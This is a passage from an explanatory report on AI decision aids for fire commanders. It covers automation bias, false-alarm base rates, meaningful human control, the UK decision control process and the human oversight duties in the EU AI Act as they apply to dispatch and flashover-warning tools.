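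In other respects, the study applies less well to fire command. The providers listened to a recording alone, whereas a commander must deal with radios and people, and there is no point during an emergency at a fire when all the information is in. The researchers also chose which recommendations would be wrong and placed them in cases that were hard to judge. A real model may instead make its mistakes in one setting, as P-Flash did in bedrooms, and a commander who has seen it succeed elsewhere would have little reason to expect them.

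Studies of other experts also suggest that the benefit depends on the situation. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots dealt with three simulated emergencies. AI support made a clear difference to how long they took in a scenario that gave them time to compare several airports. The difference was weaker in a more urgent scenario, where they mostly checked the nearest airport, which they could do quickly without AI. In the third scenario, AI support made no difference to how long they took.

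*Managing the unexpected* (2025) reports something similar for people handling alarms in a control room. In one scenario, those with AI support were more accurate and reacted faster than those who worked with only prioritised alarms and digital procedures. In another, the only reported advantage was that they acknowledged more of the alarms. So a good result in a planned, slow-moving exercise is not enough reason for a fire service to expect one during a Mayday.

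### Different commanders, different errors

Two commanders can also respond differently to the same display because they differ in how readily they accept information. Sallis, Catherwood and colleagues studied this in 19 British commanders with an average of 24 years' experience (*Situation Awareness and Habitual or Resting Bias*, 2022). Each commander took part in two realistic exercises about a year apart, first a school fire and then a care facility fire. They were under pressure because they could lose their role and part of their pay if they performed poorly.

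Right after each exercise, the commanders judged 24 or 28 statements about the incident true or false and said how confident they were. Half the statements were true. A person who is good at telling true statements from false ones has good situation awareness, but may still lean towards answering "true" or "false" when unsure. Sallis and colleagues call this lean a bias.

Commanders with a conservative bias tend to reject information and so miss some that is true, while those with a liberal bias accept more, including some that is false (false alarms). In the first exercise, 12 commanders were conservative and seven were liberal. In the second, 12 were conservative, six were liberal and one showed no bias.

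Suppose a tool forecasts flashover while the crew reports only light smoke. A commander with a conservative bias may dismiss the forecast and leave the crew inside, which is a miss if the forecast is right. One with a liberal bias may withdraw the crew at once, which ends the search unnecessarily if the forecast is wrong. Making the tool more sensitive could help the first commander but would give the second more false warnings to act on. This is an inference, because the commanders in the study had no AI. They also answered a questionnaire from memory, which may not show how they would respond to a warning during a fire.

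The bias was moderately consistent from one exercise to the next (a correlation of 0.335). Eight commanders were conservative both times and three were liberal both times. Earlier tabletop exercises had not shown this consistency, and Sallis and colleagues suggest that people fall back on habit under stress. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test the same commanders in a relaxed exercise, and 19 people is a small sample.

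In both exercises, commanders' confidence was a poor guide to how accurately they understood the incident. In the second, their average confidence score was 77 on a scale from −100 to 100, while their average awareness was 59. A commander's strong feeling that a tool is wrong, or that it has confirmed the true picture, is therefore weak evidence that the commander is right.

### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

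A commander may distrust an alarm because of experience with it. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from a real product. Suppose an alarm checks a room at regular intervals, and flashover follows 2 per cent of the checks. The alarm has 90 per cent sensitivity, meaning it gives a warning before 90 per cent of flashovers, and 90 per cent specificity, meaning it stays silent at 90 per cent of the checks that flashover does not follow.

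In 1,000 checks, flashover would follow 20 and not follow the other 980:

| | Flashover follows | No flashover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No warning | 2 | 882 | 884 |

The alarm is accurate by most standards, but only 18 of its 116 warnings (about 16 per cent) are right because safe moments far outnumber dangerous ones. If the system checked once a minute, a crew that spent 20 minutes inside would get about two false warnings on average.

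Repeated false alarms could weaken trust in the warnings. A commander who withdraws a crew five times for nothing will probably hesitate the sixth time, and the crew may too. The commander might wait for a second sign, such as smoke pushing out under pressure. That would be reasonable if the second sign came early enough, but at a flashover it may come too late.

Yet it may be right to obey an alarm that is usually wrong. The earlier threshold of about 9 per cent treats being caught in a flashover as ten times as bad as a needless withdrawal. At that threshold, the crew should leave at every warning, even though about five withdrawals in six will be unnecessary. Few people could keep to that policy for long by instinct, because nearly all their experience would make the alarm seem useless.

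The opposite problem arises when the alarm gives no warning, because it is then right 882 times out of 884. A commander would soon learn to treat silence as safety and might stop looking for other signs, which is how an error of omission begins. The commander would then be least prepared for the two flashovers the alarm missed. If both misses occurred in closed bedrooms, the overall figure would falsely reassure every crew searching one.

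Raising the alarm's specificity to 99 per cent would reduce false warnings from 98 to about ten in 1,000 checks, and nearly two-thirds of its warnings would be right. But people check a reliable machine less. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Commanders would therefore be less likely to ignore an improved alarm, but they may be more likely to rely on it when it fails.

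### Do commanders lose skill?

A commander who relies on a tool for years may become worse at the job without it, as some firefighters interviewed in Philadelphia and Rotterdam feared. This concern is reasonable because commanders rely heavily on recognition. An officer who gets a software warning that a room is about to flash over has less reason to study the smoke, and may learn less from each fire.

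None of the fire studies described so far measured this loss of skill. The Austrian commanders used their tool at a single simulated incident, which is far too short a time to lose a skill. To measure the loss, a service would have to test commanders without the tool after they had used it for months, and compare their results with their own earlier ones and with those of officers who had never used it.

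The closest measured evidence is about learning and comes from ordinary people making decisions about nutrition. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers on a crowdsourcing website learned more when an AI gave them an explanation without a recommendation than when they had no AI. They showed no measurable learning when the AI gave a recommendation after they had decided. The explanation probably made them work out the answer themselves, a step the recommendation let them skip.

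The nutrition task differs greatly from commanding at a fire. The result also concerns failing to learn a skill rather than losing one, so it is more worrying for new officers than for commanders with 20 years' experience. One surgical resident in the trauma study said that, as a junior trainee, they felt they were learning from the AI and would be more afraid to go against it. A new fire officer could likewise treat the tool as a teacher and pick up its mistakes.

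A decision aid can also help officers build skill, at least in training. In Perry's work, less-experienced commanders became more accurate when the system showed them the important information and they received feedback. Real fires provide much poorer feedback. If a crew withdraws because of a flashover warning and the room does not flash over, the commander may never find out whether the warning was false or opening a window on the way out prevented the flashover.

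## How can a commander keep real control of the decision?

A commander can have the final say at a fire and still have little influence over what happens. Researchers discuss this problem using the term *meaningful human control*, which comes from debates about autonomous weapons. It means that the person has the information, time, ability and power to change the outcome.

*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) describes two conditions that philosophers set for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, both technically and morally, what it can do and what its effects may be.

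These conditions are too abstract to apply at a fire. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) is more practical. It requires that people make all the moral decisions and have enough time, information and situation awareness to do so. A machine may still carry out a moral decision that a person made in advance.

### Four tests for the fireground

Applied to a fire, the definition gives four tests, and a commander with full formal authority can fail any of them.

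1. Information: does the commander know enough to judge the advice? Some of the Rotterdam staff interviewed by Mioch and colleagues feared that people would assume drone pictures were current, or forget that the drone had not filmed everything. A commander who approves an attack from an old picture is deciding about a fire that has since changed.
2. Time: can the commander decide before the outcome is fixed? With a short flashover warning and a crew deep inside the building, the answer may be no.
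3. Competence: can the commander recognise a wrong answer? Johnson and Marshall, in *AI can support the fire service — but only if safety leads*, point out that guidance on fires in large battery installations has changed quickly. An AI tool may confidently give an outdated answer, and an officer with little experience is less likely to notice.
4. Power to override: does the commander's order change what happens? It may not if the crew has already left on an automatic signal, or if the dispatch software blocks the order. A commander who expects punishment for rejecting the advice also has less power than the rules suggest.

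Doing well on one test does not make up for failing another. For example, perfect information is no use to a commander who has no time to act on it. But commanders often lack information and time without AI too, so a fair assessment of a tool would depend on whether it gives them more control than they had before.

A commander can feel in control of a decision without actually controlling it. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) propose measuring subjective, normative and moral control separately, and designed an experiment on triage in a simulated pandemic to test this. Measuring the feeling of control separately makes sense for fires, because the British commanders studied by Sallis and colleagues were often confident without understanding the incident well.

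Several measures could help a commander pass the four tests. The strongest evidence from serving commanders concerns training in the UK decision control process, but that research did not involve AI.

| Measure | Test it mainly helps with | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a view before seeing the advice | Competence | Trauma doctors, a fire chief's opinion |
| Showing uncertainty and the age of data | Information | Dutch focus groups, US Army cadets |
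| An officer between tool and commander | Information | Dutch focus groups |
| Drills and a manual fallback | Competence, power to override | Dutch focus groups, a fire chief's opinion |
| Decision control questions | Competence | Experiments with UK commanders, without AI |
| Letting machines prompt only withdrawal | Power to override | Reasoning from the costs of mistakes |
| Giving people the morally sensitive decisions | Power to override | An experiment with people who were not commanders |

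### Forming a view before seeing the advice

Commanders may keep more control of the decision if they make their own judgement before seeing the tool's recommendation. Drummond and colleagues list anchoring, in which a first judgement limits what a person goes on to consider, among the common biases in emergency management. A commander who starts from the tool's recommendation may therefore consider only variations on it. If the commander has already made a judgement, a disagreement with the tool is a useful sign that one of the two assessments is missing something.

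A tool could hold back its tactical advice until the first officer on scene has made the arrival report by radio. Officers already have to make this report, so waiting for it would add little delay.

Brian Schaeffer, fire chief of Columbia, Missouri, suggests a stricter version in FireRescue1's *When the machine thinks for us*. He would make officers justify an AI-derived plan as if no computer were involved, and explain what the machine missed. This is one chief's opinion, and his main example is planning for a downtown event. An officer has time to write this explanation for an event next week, but not while a crew is in danger.

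The measure protects against bad advice partly by making all advice less influential, so commanders can also hold on to their own mistakes when the advice is good. The trauma providers mostly kept their wrong answers after seeing a correct recommendation. A commander who has just announced an offensive strategy over the radio may be even more reluctant to change it.

Holding back a tool's advice until the commander has finished an assessment is unsuitable for urgent warnings. A crew could die while a flashover forecast was withheld. The approach makes more sense for recommendations about strategy or resources, where a minute's delay does less harm.

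### Showing uncertainty and the age of data

A crew's position on a screen becomes less reliable as the crew moves. Even a crawling crew could move 12 metres in 40 seconds, which is enough to put it in a different room from the one shown. Delay also shortens the warning a forecast gives. If a 30-second flashover warning takes ten seconds to reach the commander, only 20 seconds are left.

The display should show how old each reading is, preferably on the map itself. Drummond and colleagues note that pictures influence people more than written information does, so a clear map could still mislead if the age of its data appears only in small print. A better design might draw a circle around a crew's last known position and widen it as time passes.

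Uncertainty is harder to show, because a commander cannot learn from a figure such as "70 per cent" why the forecast might be wrong. It would help more to know that two detectors have failed, or that the model missed most flashovers in bedrooms when researchers tested it on real fires. The West Point cadets relied more on an adviser they knew to be well tested, so people can use this kind of information, at least in a simple task. But developers can provide it only if they have tested the tool in conditions like those at the fire.

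Every extra item also takes attention, which may be why the strain display raised the Austrian commanders' cognitive load during a Mayday. Fading a reading to show that it is old would probably take less of a commander's attention than adding another number.

### An officer between the tool and the commander

A trained officer can check a tool's output so the commander doesn't have to watch it, which is the purpose of Rotterdam's proposed Officer Digital Intelligence. Participants in Mioch and colleagues' focus groups said this officer would need to know the commander's and dispatcher's jobs well enough to judge what each needs to hear and when. Otherwise the officer could interrupt or overload them, or cause misunderstandings. The participants wanted the officer to support decisions but not make them.

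Keeping real control may be difficult in practice. In the researchers' example, AIDA recommends one vehicle for a fire, and the officer agrees and passes the advice on to the dispatcher. The dispatcher may find the recommendation harder to reject because a colleague has already endorsed it. The officer could reduce this problem by also passing on the grounds for the advice and any doubts about it, for example that it is based on past requests and takes no account of who is in the building today.

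The evidence for the role is limited because the researchers tried to keep the sessions focused on the software rather than the new post. The comments show what staff thought the job would require, but not whether such an officer would catch a tool's mistakes.

Relaying a message also takes time. If a commander has five seconds to act on a flashover forecast, the officer could use up all of them by reading it first. The officer would be more useful for decisions that allow several minutes, such as whether to request specialist crews. But the first commander at a fire may have only one crew and no support staff, so there may be no officer available.

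### Practising with tools that are wrong or broken

*Supporting Responsible Human-AI Cooperation for Emergency Responders* (Mioch, 2025) sets out an unfinished framework for turning the values that AI could affect, such as a responder's autonomy, into design requirements. To prevent dependence on AI, staff would train extensively in how the system works, how to evaluate its advice and how to do the job when it fails. The system would also explain its advice in a way suited to the user's role.

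These requirements come from focus groups with fire service staff, so they reflect what staff thought would help. The next stage is to design how responders and AI will cooperate, first in a paper prototype and then in a mock-up that responders can try. A further study will develop ways to evaluate the design. The framework does not yet provide evidence that the training works.

Drills in which the screen goes blank teach commanders to rebuild their picture of the fire by radio, but everyone knows that the tool has failed. If the screen instead shows a crew on the wrong floor, the commander first has to notice the error. This second kind of drill is closer to the danger that worries firefighters most, which is trusting a tool that appears to be working.

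Schaeffer recommends regular practice without software and "AI versus instinct" exercises, in which officers compare their own plan with the software's. Instructors would have to decide how often the tool should be wrong in these exercises. Officers will learn to ignore a tool that is wrong in every drill, but if it is wrong in one drill out of ten, an officer who trains once a month will see it make a mistake only about once a year. Instructors could make errors more common than in real use, provided they tell officers the real rate afterwards.

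A manual fallback works only if somebody has kept the manual record up to date. If an electronic board freezes after half an hour and there is no paper record, the commander would have to radio every crew to find out who is inside and how much air they have, perhaps in the middle of an emergency. A human assistant could prevent this by copying each crew's location, entry time and air pressure onto a paper board every few minutes. This would take up one person's attention throughout the incident to guard against a failure that may be rare.

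### The UK decision control process

The UK's decision control process gives commanders a quick way to question any decision, whether or not it involves AI. According to NFCC, it has four stages: situation, plan, decision controls and action. The decision controls are three questions:

1. Why am I doing this?
2. What do I expect to happen?
3. Are the benefits worth the risks?

Commanders should ask these questions before acting when they can, or as soon as possible afterwards if they have gone straight from the situation to an action. The second question covers the cues they expect to see if the decision is working. Commanders also keep monitoring the incident and comparing actual progress with what they expected.

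The main evidence for the three questions comes from *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue Environments* (Cohen-Hatton and Honey, 2015). Cohen-Hatton and Honey ran three experiments with serving UK commanders, who received about an hour of either standard training or training in the questions. Both groups watched 11 clips of a rescue from a car in floodwater and explained after each one what they would do next. Those trained in the questions had to refer to them in their answers.

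The commanders then ran incidents while a camera recorded them. The first experiment used virtual reality to simulate a house fire, a road crash and a fire in a skip (a large rubbish container). The second recreated the same incidents on a training ground with real crews. For the third, the researchers set fire to a former accommodation building, and commanders responded as they would to an emergency.

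In all three experiments, commanders with standard training usually went straight from assessing the situation to acting, as UK commanders had done at real incidents. Those trained in the questions were more likely to state a plan before acting. The researchers also counted how often commanders anticipated what might happen next and measured how quickly they responded to unexpected events. The table gives the average for standard training first, then the average for training in the questions.

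| Setting | Commanders | Signs of anticipation | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 46 | 5.0 and 11.8 | 5.7 s and 4.5 s |
| Training ground | 10 | 3.2 and 4.8 | 2.6 s and 1.8 s |
| Live burn | 24 | 0.9 and 4.9 | 1.5 s and 2.7 s |

The differences in anticipation were statistically significant in virtual reality and at the live burn, but none of the differences in response time were. This is too weak a basis for Drummond and colleagues' conclusion that the questions do not slow commanders down. At the live burn, commanders trained in the questions took 1.2 seconds longer on average, and with so few people the results are compatible with a delay of up to about 2.6 seconds. A delay that long would hardly matter at most incidents, but it would take up about half of a five-second window for acting on a flashover warning.

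The experiments are impressive for using experienced commanders and, in one case, a real fire. Their main weakness is that the training asked commanders to talk about goals and expectations, and the researchers then counted explicit planning. Some commanders may have planned as they did before but voiced their plans more often. Saying a plan aloud could still help the crew, but Cohen-Hatton and Honey acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of better communication or decisions. They also ran the virtual reality tests within an hour of the training, so it's unclear how long the effect lasts.

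The research nevertheless changed national guidance, according to Cardiff University's *Improving decision making in the emergency services*. Drummond and colleagues think the process can help commanders notice threats they would otherwise miss. They also warn against relying too much on analysis, because people can do only a limited amount of it under pressure.

### Would the three questions catch bad advice?

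None of these experiments included an AI tool, so any answer has to come from reasoning about how the questions work.

A commander who asks "Why am I doing this?" would catch advice that serves the wrong goal. For example, if a regional system recommends sending one vehicle so that others stay free, the commander may realise that the advice reflects the region's needs more than those of this fire. The system's recommendation is not itself a goal, so a commander who takes the question seriously has to find another reason or reject the advice.

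Asking "What do I expect to happen?" helps the commander find out if the advice was wrong. If a tool places the fire in the kitchen and the commander sends a hose crew there, the smoke should turn whitish within about a minute. If it doesn't, the fire may be somewhere else. This check is useful, but the crew is already inside by the time the commander can make it.

A commander who asks "Are the benefits worth the risks?" can still miss an error in the tool's estimate. Suppose a tool puts the chance of flashover in a closed bedroom at 5 per cent, when it is really 30 per cent. The commander correctly applies the earlier threshold of about 9 per cent and keeps the crew inside, even though the real risk is well above it.

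A fourth question would help: "What is this advice based on, and what could it have missed?" A commander could often answer it quickly if the screen showed which detectors had failed. If the tool didn't give this information, the question would at least remind the commander to ask the crew what they could see and feel.

The questions are less useful when a tool fails to give a warning, because commanders ask them when they are about to decide something, and a missing warning does not prompt a decision. The monitoring in the UK process is better protection, especially if the commander reviews the crew's position at set times, whether or not the tool has given a warning.

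### Machines may prompt a withdrawal but never an entry

Another way to protect the commander's control is to limit what a machine may do. One rule is that it may prompt a crew to withdraw but may never send a crew in or declare a scene safe. A needless withdrawal usually just wastes time, while a needless entry can kill people. The Rotterdam staff's unease about sending fewer vehicles shows a similar caution, though it concerned dispatch and not crews inside a building.

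False alarms are the first difficulty. The alarm in the earlier example would give about two false warnings during a crew's 20 minutes inside. Each time the commander obeyed one, a crew six metres inside would need 20 seconds to crawl out, perhaps a minute outside while the commander checked, and 20 seconds to return. If the commander obeyed both, the withdrawals would take 200 seconds, or a sixth of the crew's time.

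That might be acceptable in an empty warehouse but could be fatal for someone breathing smoke in a bedroom. Because the rule leaves the decision with a person, the commander could refuse some prompts, but might refuse the correct one. The rule therefore limits the harm a machine can do without making its warnings more reliable.

The ban on declaring a scene safe is also easy to break by accident. A green symbol on a screen or an alarm that stops suggests safety, even if the manual says otherwise. A display could instead show "no warning" and list the detectors that are working. After a withdrawal, the crew would go back in only when the commander ordered it, not just because the alarm had stopped.

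The problem is harder when an occupant is trapped, because withdrawal is safer for the crew but not for the person left behind. A machine that is only allowed to prompt withdrawal always pushes the decision towards the crew's safety. This may help counter goal seduction, since crews may feel honour-bound to attempt a rescue even against orders, as Drummond and colleagues point out. But the prompt doesn't show whether a particular rescue is worth the risk.

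Cohen-Hatton and Honey's scenarios included a sudden rise in temperature that signalled a flashover while someone still needed rescue. The researchers measured how quickly commanders responded to unexpected events but did not report whether they withdrew the crew, so the study does not show how commanders would handle such a prompt.

With a 30-second warning, there may be no time to ask the crew whether they have found anyone. The commander could decide before the crew goes in, with an order such as "leave at once if the alarm sounds, unless you have hold of a casualty". The alarm would then trigger a decision that a person had already made, which the military definition of meaningful human control allows. The crew's officer would apply the exception, because the officer knows whether the crew has found someone.

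This order would give the commander more real control than having a few seconds to veto. But it goes further than a prompt, because the crew leaves without a new order. It also depends on the commander foreseeing what might happen. A crew that can hear a child but hasn't reached her would have to leave, which the commander may not have intended.

### Giving people the morally sensitive decisions

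Designers could instead divide decisions between human and machine by how morally sensitive they are. Rotterdam's fire department already uses remote-controlled robots to explore buildings too dangerous for firefighters and put out fires in them. Verhagen and colleagues describe a more independent robot that would rate the moral sensitivity of each situation, hand sensitive decisions to a human operator and make the rest itself. The operator could take back any decision.

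The danger is that the robot treats a sensitive decision as routine and a busy operator fails to notice, which Verhagen and colleagues call a miss. If the operator notices and takes the decision back, that is a hit. Taking back a decision that was routine is a false alarm, which wastes time but leaves a person in charge.

Verhagen and colleagues held a focus group with five experts on how to measure this kind of control. One conclusion was that a good outcome is not enough to show that the operator had control, because an operator who never looked at the screen might have been lucky. To find out why an outcome occurred, the researchers propose measuring people's awareness and responses in a simulation and interviewing them afterwards.

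Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) later tested the idea in an experiment described in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*. They recruited 72 people from a university and through personal contacts, and asked them to search 14 simulated offices for victims together with an AI agent. The decisions included whether to switch from searching to fighting the fire, and whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured person.

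To build the agent, the researchers asked expert firefighters which features of a fire mattered most, such as the temperature and the number of victims. Another 54 people then rated how morally sensitive different situations were. The agent used these ratings to predict the sensitivity of each new situation and decide who should handle it.

Each participant worked with two versions of the agent, one of which kept more decisions for itself. With the less autonomous version, participants had more moral trust in the agent, agreed more with how it divided the decisions and had more meaningful human control. Participants who also saw the possible consequences of each decision disagreed with the agent more often and took back more decisions, especially in the more sensitive situations.

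This suggests that explaining what is at stake can make people step in, while displaying the agent's calculations may not. They did not necessarily make better decisions, and a commander who took back many decisions at a real fire could become overloaded. The participants were also unlikely to cause harm, because a bad order to go in could not kill the simulated firefighters, who always turned back when conditions were too dangerous.

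## What do laws and fire service standards require?

American and British rules put people in command at emergencies but do little to regulate the software those people use. The European Union's AI Act regulates that software, though it covers tools that dispatch crews more clearly than tools that warn a crew already inside a building. Most of the Act's duties for fire services start on 2 December 2027.

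### Command rules in the United States

The National Incident Management System (NIMS) is the federal government's common framework for managing emergencies and includes the incident command system. Johnson and Marshall recount that the federal government began requiring incident command in the early 2000s because it had solved real coordination failures. The government enforces this requirement mainly through funding, since a 2003 presidential directive makes adopting NIMS a condition for state and local bodies to receive federal preparedness grants. NIMS does not always put one person in charge, because it also allows unified command, in which several agencies set objectives jointly.

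The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, has a stricter rule for hazardous substances. Under the rule, quoted in OSHA's *Safety Aspects*, the senior emergency official who responds "shall become the individual in charge" of incident command at the site, and all responders and their communications then go through that person. OSHA (1994) explained in a letter that an employer needs a designated and trained person on site, and can't name a manager who would have to come in from elsewhere.

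Washington State requires "a single individual" to act as incident commander, under the Washington Administrative Code's *Implement and maintain an incident command system (ICS)*. If the first employee to arrive has no commander training, they may still take control, but only within their role and training level.

The federal rule applies to actual or threatened releases of hazardous substances, according to OSHA's *Inspection Procedures for 29 CFR 1910.120 and 1926.65, Paragraph (q)* (2007), so it does not obviously cover an ordinary house fire. OSHA also has no direct authority over city and county fire departments. They are instead covered by state plans such as Washington's or by a matching Environmental Protection Agency rule.

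The rule also requires the commander to appoint a safety official, who can change, suspend or stop operations that put personnel in imminent danger, according to the trade publication ISHN. The official can therefore halt such an operation without the commander's consent. An automatic evacuation signal would have a similar effect, but the rule gives this power to a person at the scene, not a device.

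The National Fire Protection Association's (NFPA) command standard, NFPA 1561, gives the incident commander overall authority for managing the incident. In 2024, the association merged it into NFPA 1550, a broader standard on responders' health and safety. NFPA standards are voluntary unless a state or city adopts them as law. For the largest wildfires, the National Wildfire Coordinating Group's job description, which is not a statute, makes the commander "responsible for all aspects of emergency response" and requires a record of significant decisions.

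The hazardous-materials rule requires the commander to be a trained individual, so software could not take command. But the rule sets no clear limit on how far that individual may rely on software, and a commander who approved every recommendation without reading it would still be in charge.

### Command rules in the United Kingdom

The Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004 is the main statute in England and Wales. Under section 7, a fire and rescue authority must make provision for extinguishing fires and protecting life and property in the event of fire. Section 44 allows an employee with the authority's written authorisation to do anything they reasonably believe necessary for those purposes, including forcing their way into a building.

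These sections place a duty on an organisation and give powers to its employees, but they do not specify who commands. The commander's role comes from services' own procedures and from national operational guidance, which includes the decision control process. The guidance is advice on good practice, so a service that departs from it does not automatically break the law.

Under section 44, a person has to hold the reasonable belief. An AI flashover forecast could be one of the grounds for that belief, but the section gives the software no powers of its own.

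### Which tools does the EU treat as high-risk?

The AI Act permits high-risk systems subject to conditions. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, and systems "to be used to dispatch, or to establish priority in the dispatching of" emergency services, including firefighters. The European Emergency Number Association reproduces the wording in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*.

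The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of what falls under this point. The Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026. It is not binding, and the final version will not be either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The draft classifies a tool by its intended purpose, so keeping a person in charge does not take it off the list. The provider (the organisation that develops the tool) can claim an exemption if the tool does only a narrow procedural task, prepares for a person's assessment, improves work a person has already completed, or detects patterns in past decisions. A tool that profiles individuals cannot be exempted.

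| Example in the Commission's draft | Classification |
|---|---|
| Flags life-threatening calls in a queue, while a person decides the priority | High-risk |
| Transcribes poor-quality calls and picks out keywords | Outside point 5(d) |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and recommends how to allocate staff | High-risk |
| Models how wildfires could spread, with no link to dispatch | Outside point 5(d) |
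| Interprets weather risks in advance to help position crews | Covered but exempt |
| Combines drone, sensor and responder data for the commander on site | Covered but exempt |
| Simulates fires for training | Outside point 5(d) |

A small difference in purpose can decide whether a tool is high-risk. The transcription tool in the table is outside point 5(d), but another of the Commission's examples, which transcribes calls and detects keywords that suggest a medical emergency, is high-risk because it helps to classify the call. Motorola's Assist, which highlights phrases such as "heart attack", could be inside or outside point 5(d), depending on what the company intends the highlighting to do.

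Rotterdam's planned resource module would probably be high-risk. It would recommend how many vehicles to send to a fire, much as the wildfire tool recommends how to allocate staff. The exempt weather tool works before an emergency, whereas AIDA would advise on one that had already begun. The region could still argue for an exemption because a dispatcher confirms each recommendation, just as a commander confirms the weather tool's output. The draft isn't entirely consistent on whether such confirmation matters. Human involvement alone can't exempt a tool, yet the commander's confirmation is part of the stated reason for exempting the weather tool.

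A flashover forecast is probably outside point 5(d), because the crew is already at the fire and ordering it out of a building is not dispatching it. This is an inference from the wording, since the Commission gives no example of such a forecast. If the developer added a recommendation to send a second crew, the tool's purpose would include dispatch, and point 5(d) would probably apply.

The forecast could still be high-risk under the Act if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products that need assessment by an outside body. Firefighters' breathing apparatus is one of these products under EU rules on protective equipment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, defines a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property. A flashover or air-supply forecast built into breathing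 apparatus seems to meet that description, but the same forecast on a commander's tablet might not be covered.

Oddly, a tool that chooses between one vehicle and two would have to meet the full set of duties, while a tool that influences whether a crew stays in a burning house might be exempt from nearly all of them. This is probably because point 5(d) belongs to a part of Annex III about access to essential services, so it is mainly about people waiting for help and not the firefighters who provide it.

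AIDA's drone video module is probably covered by point 5(d) but exempt. In the Commission's closest example, a system shows the commander on site where casualties are and their body temperatures. That system is exempt because it organises existing facts without ranking the casualties. Counting the firefighters, ambulance staff and civilians in a picture is a similar task. If the module began to recommend which casualty to reach first, it would probably lose the exemption. The Commission includes its example under point 5(d) because of a link to patient triage, so a drone tool that only mapped flames might not be covered at all.

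Rotterdam might not be able to classify the two modules separately. When several components together materially influence a decision, the European Commission would assess them as one system, so that developers can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts. If the video summaries fed into the vehicle recommendation, both modules would probably be high-risk. The same approach applies to linked AI agents, such as those Sethi and Saylors propose for the command post.

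Crew monitoring could come under a different part of Annex III, which covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A display of remaining air probably wouldn't count, but software that used the same data to score individual firefighters might.

The provider of an exempt tool must still document why the exemption applies before selling the tool or putting it into service, and must register the tool in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the documentation.

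### What human oversight has to include

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider has to enable the people responsible for oversight, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
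- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

This list closely matches three of the four tests of real control: information, competence and the power to override. It does not mention the fourth, time. A regulator could argue that nobody can effectively oversee a system in five seconds, but the article sets no minimum time.

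The stop procedure has to leave the system in a safe state. For a dispatch tool, that could mean going back to the preset number of vehicles. A safe state is harder to define for an automatic evacuation signal, since a crew may be in danger if it stays and a casualty may die if the crew leaves.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it places the duty on the wrong organisation, or at least on only one of the two that matter. The provider must make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias arises where people use the system. A software company can warn about over-reliance in its manual and design the screen well, but it cannot control how many radios a commander is handling or whether the fire service punishes officers who reject the system's advice.

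They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because showing that someone was biased often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. This problem is particularly serious at a fire, because once the crew has withdrawn, no one may ever find out that the warning was false.

The duty also covers only the mistake of trusting AI too much. Laux and Ruschemeier list algorithm aversion among the biases missing from the Act, yet the trauma doctors described earlier were more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. Training that warned commanders only about overtrust could make them even more likely to dismiss a correct warning. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both the provider and the organisation using the system should be accountable.

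### What the fire service itself has to do

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must follow the provider's instructions, and must assign and support overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority". A dispatcher who needed a supervisor's permission to send more vehicles than the software advised would hardly have that authority.

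The service must also ensure that the data it supplies are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Some investigations into firefighter deaths take longer, so a service would be wise to keep the logs of serious incidents until any inquiry ends.

An employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work. A public fire service must also check that the system is in the EU database, and may not use it if it isn't listed there.

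If the service has reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay, and suspend use. If a dispatch tool repeatedly sent too few crews to care homes, for example, the service would have to stop using it, possibly at short notice, so dispatchers would need to stay in practice at working without it. After a serious incident, the service must inform the provider immediately, and then the regulator.

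A service that develops its own system can be both provider and deployer. Rotterdam's safety region may be both for AIDA, and would then have to meet the duties for design as well as those for users.

### When the duties start

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but European Union legislation of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The duties for AI in regulated products, which could include breathing apparatus, start on 2 August 2028.

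Systems already in use before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public fire service that started using a dispatch tool in November 2027 and left its design unchanged could use it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied.

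Providers and deployers already have to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, whether or not a tool is high-risk. The original requirement was stricter: they had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The EU dropped it in July 2026, partly because of the burden on smaller organisations.

### Advice without legal force

Fire services can also draw on voluntary advice, such as CPSE's recommendation to write an AI policy.

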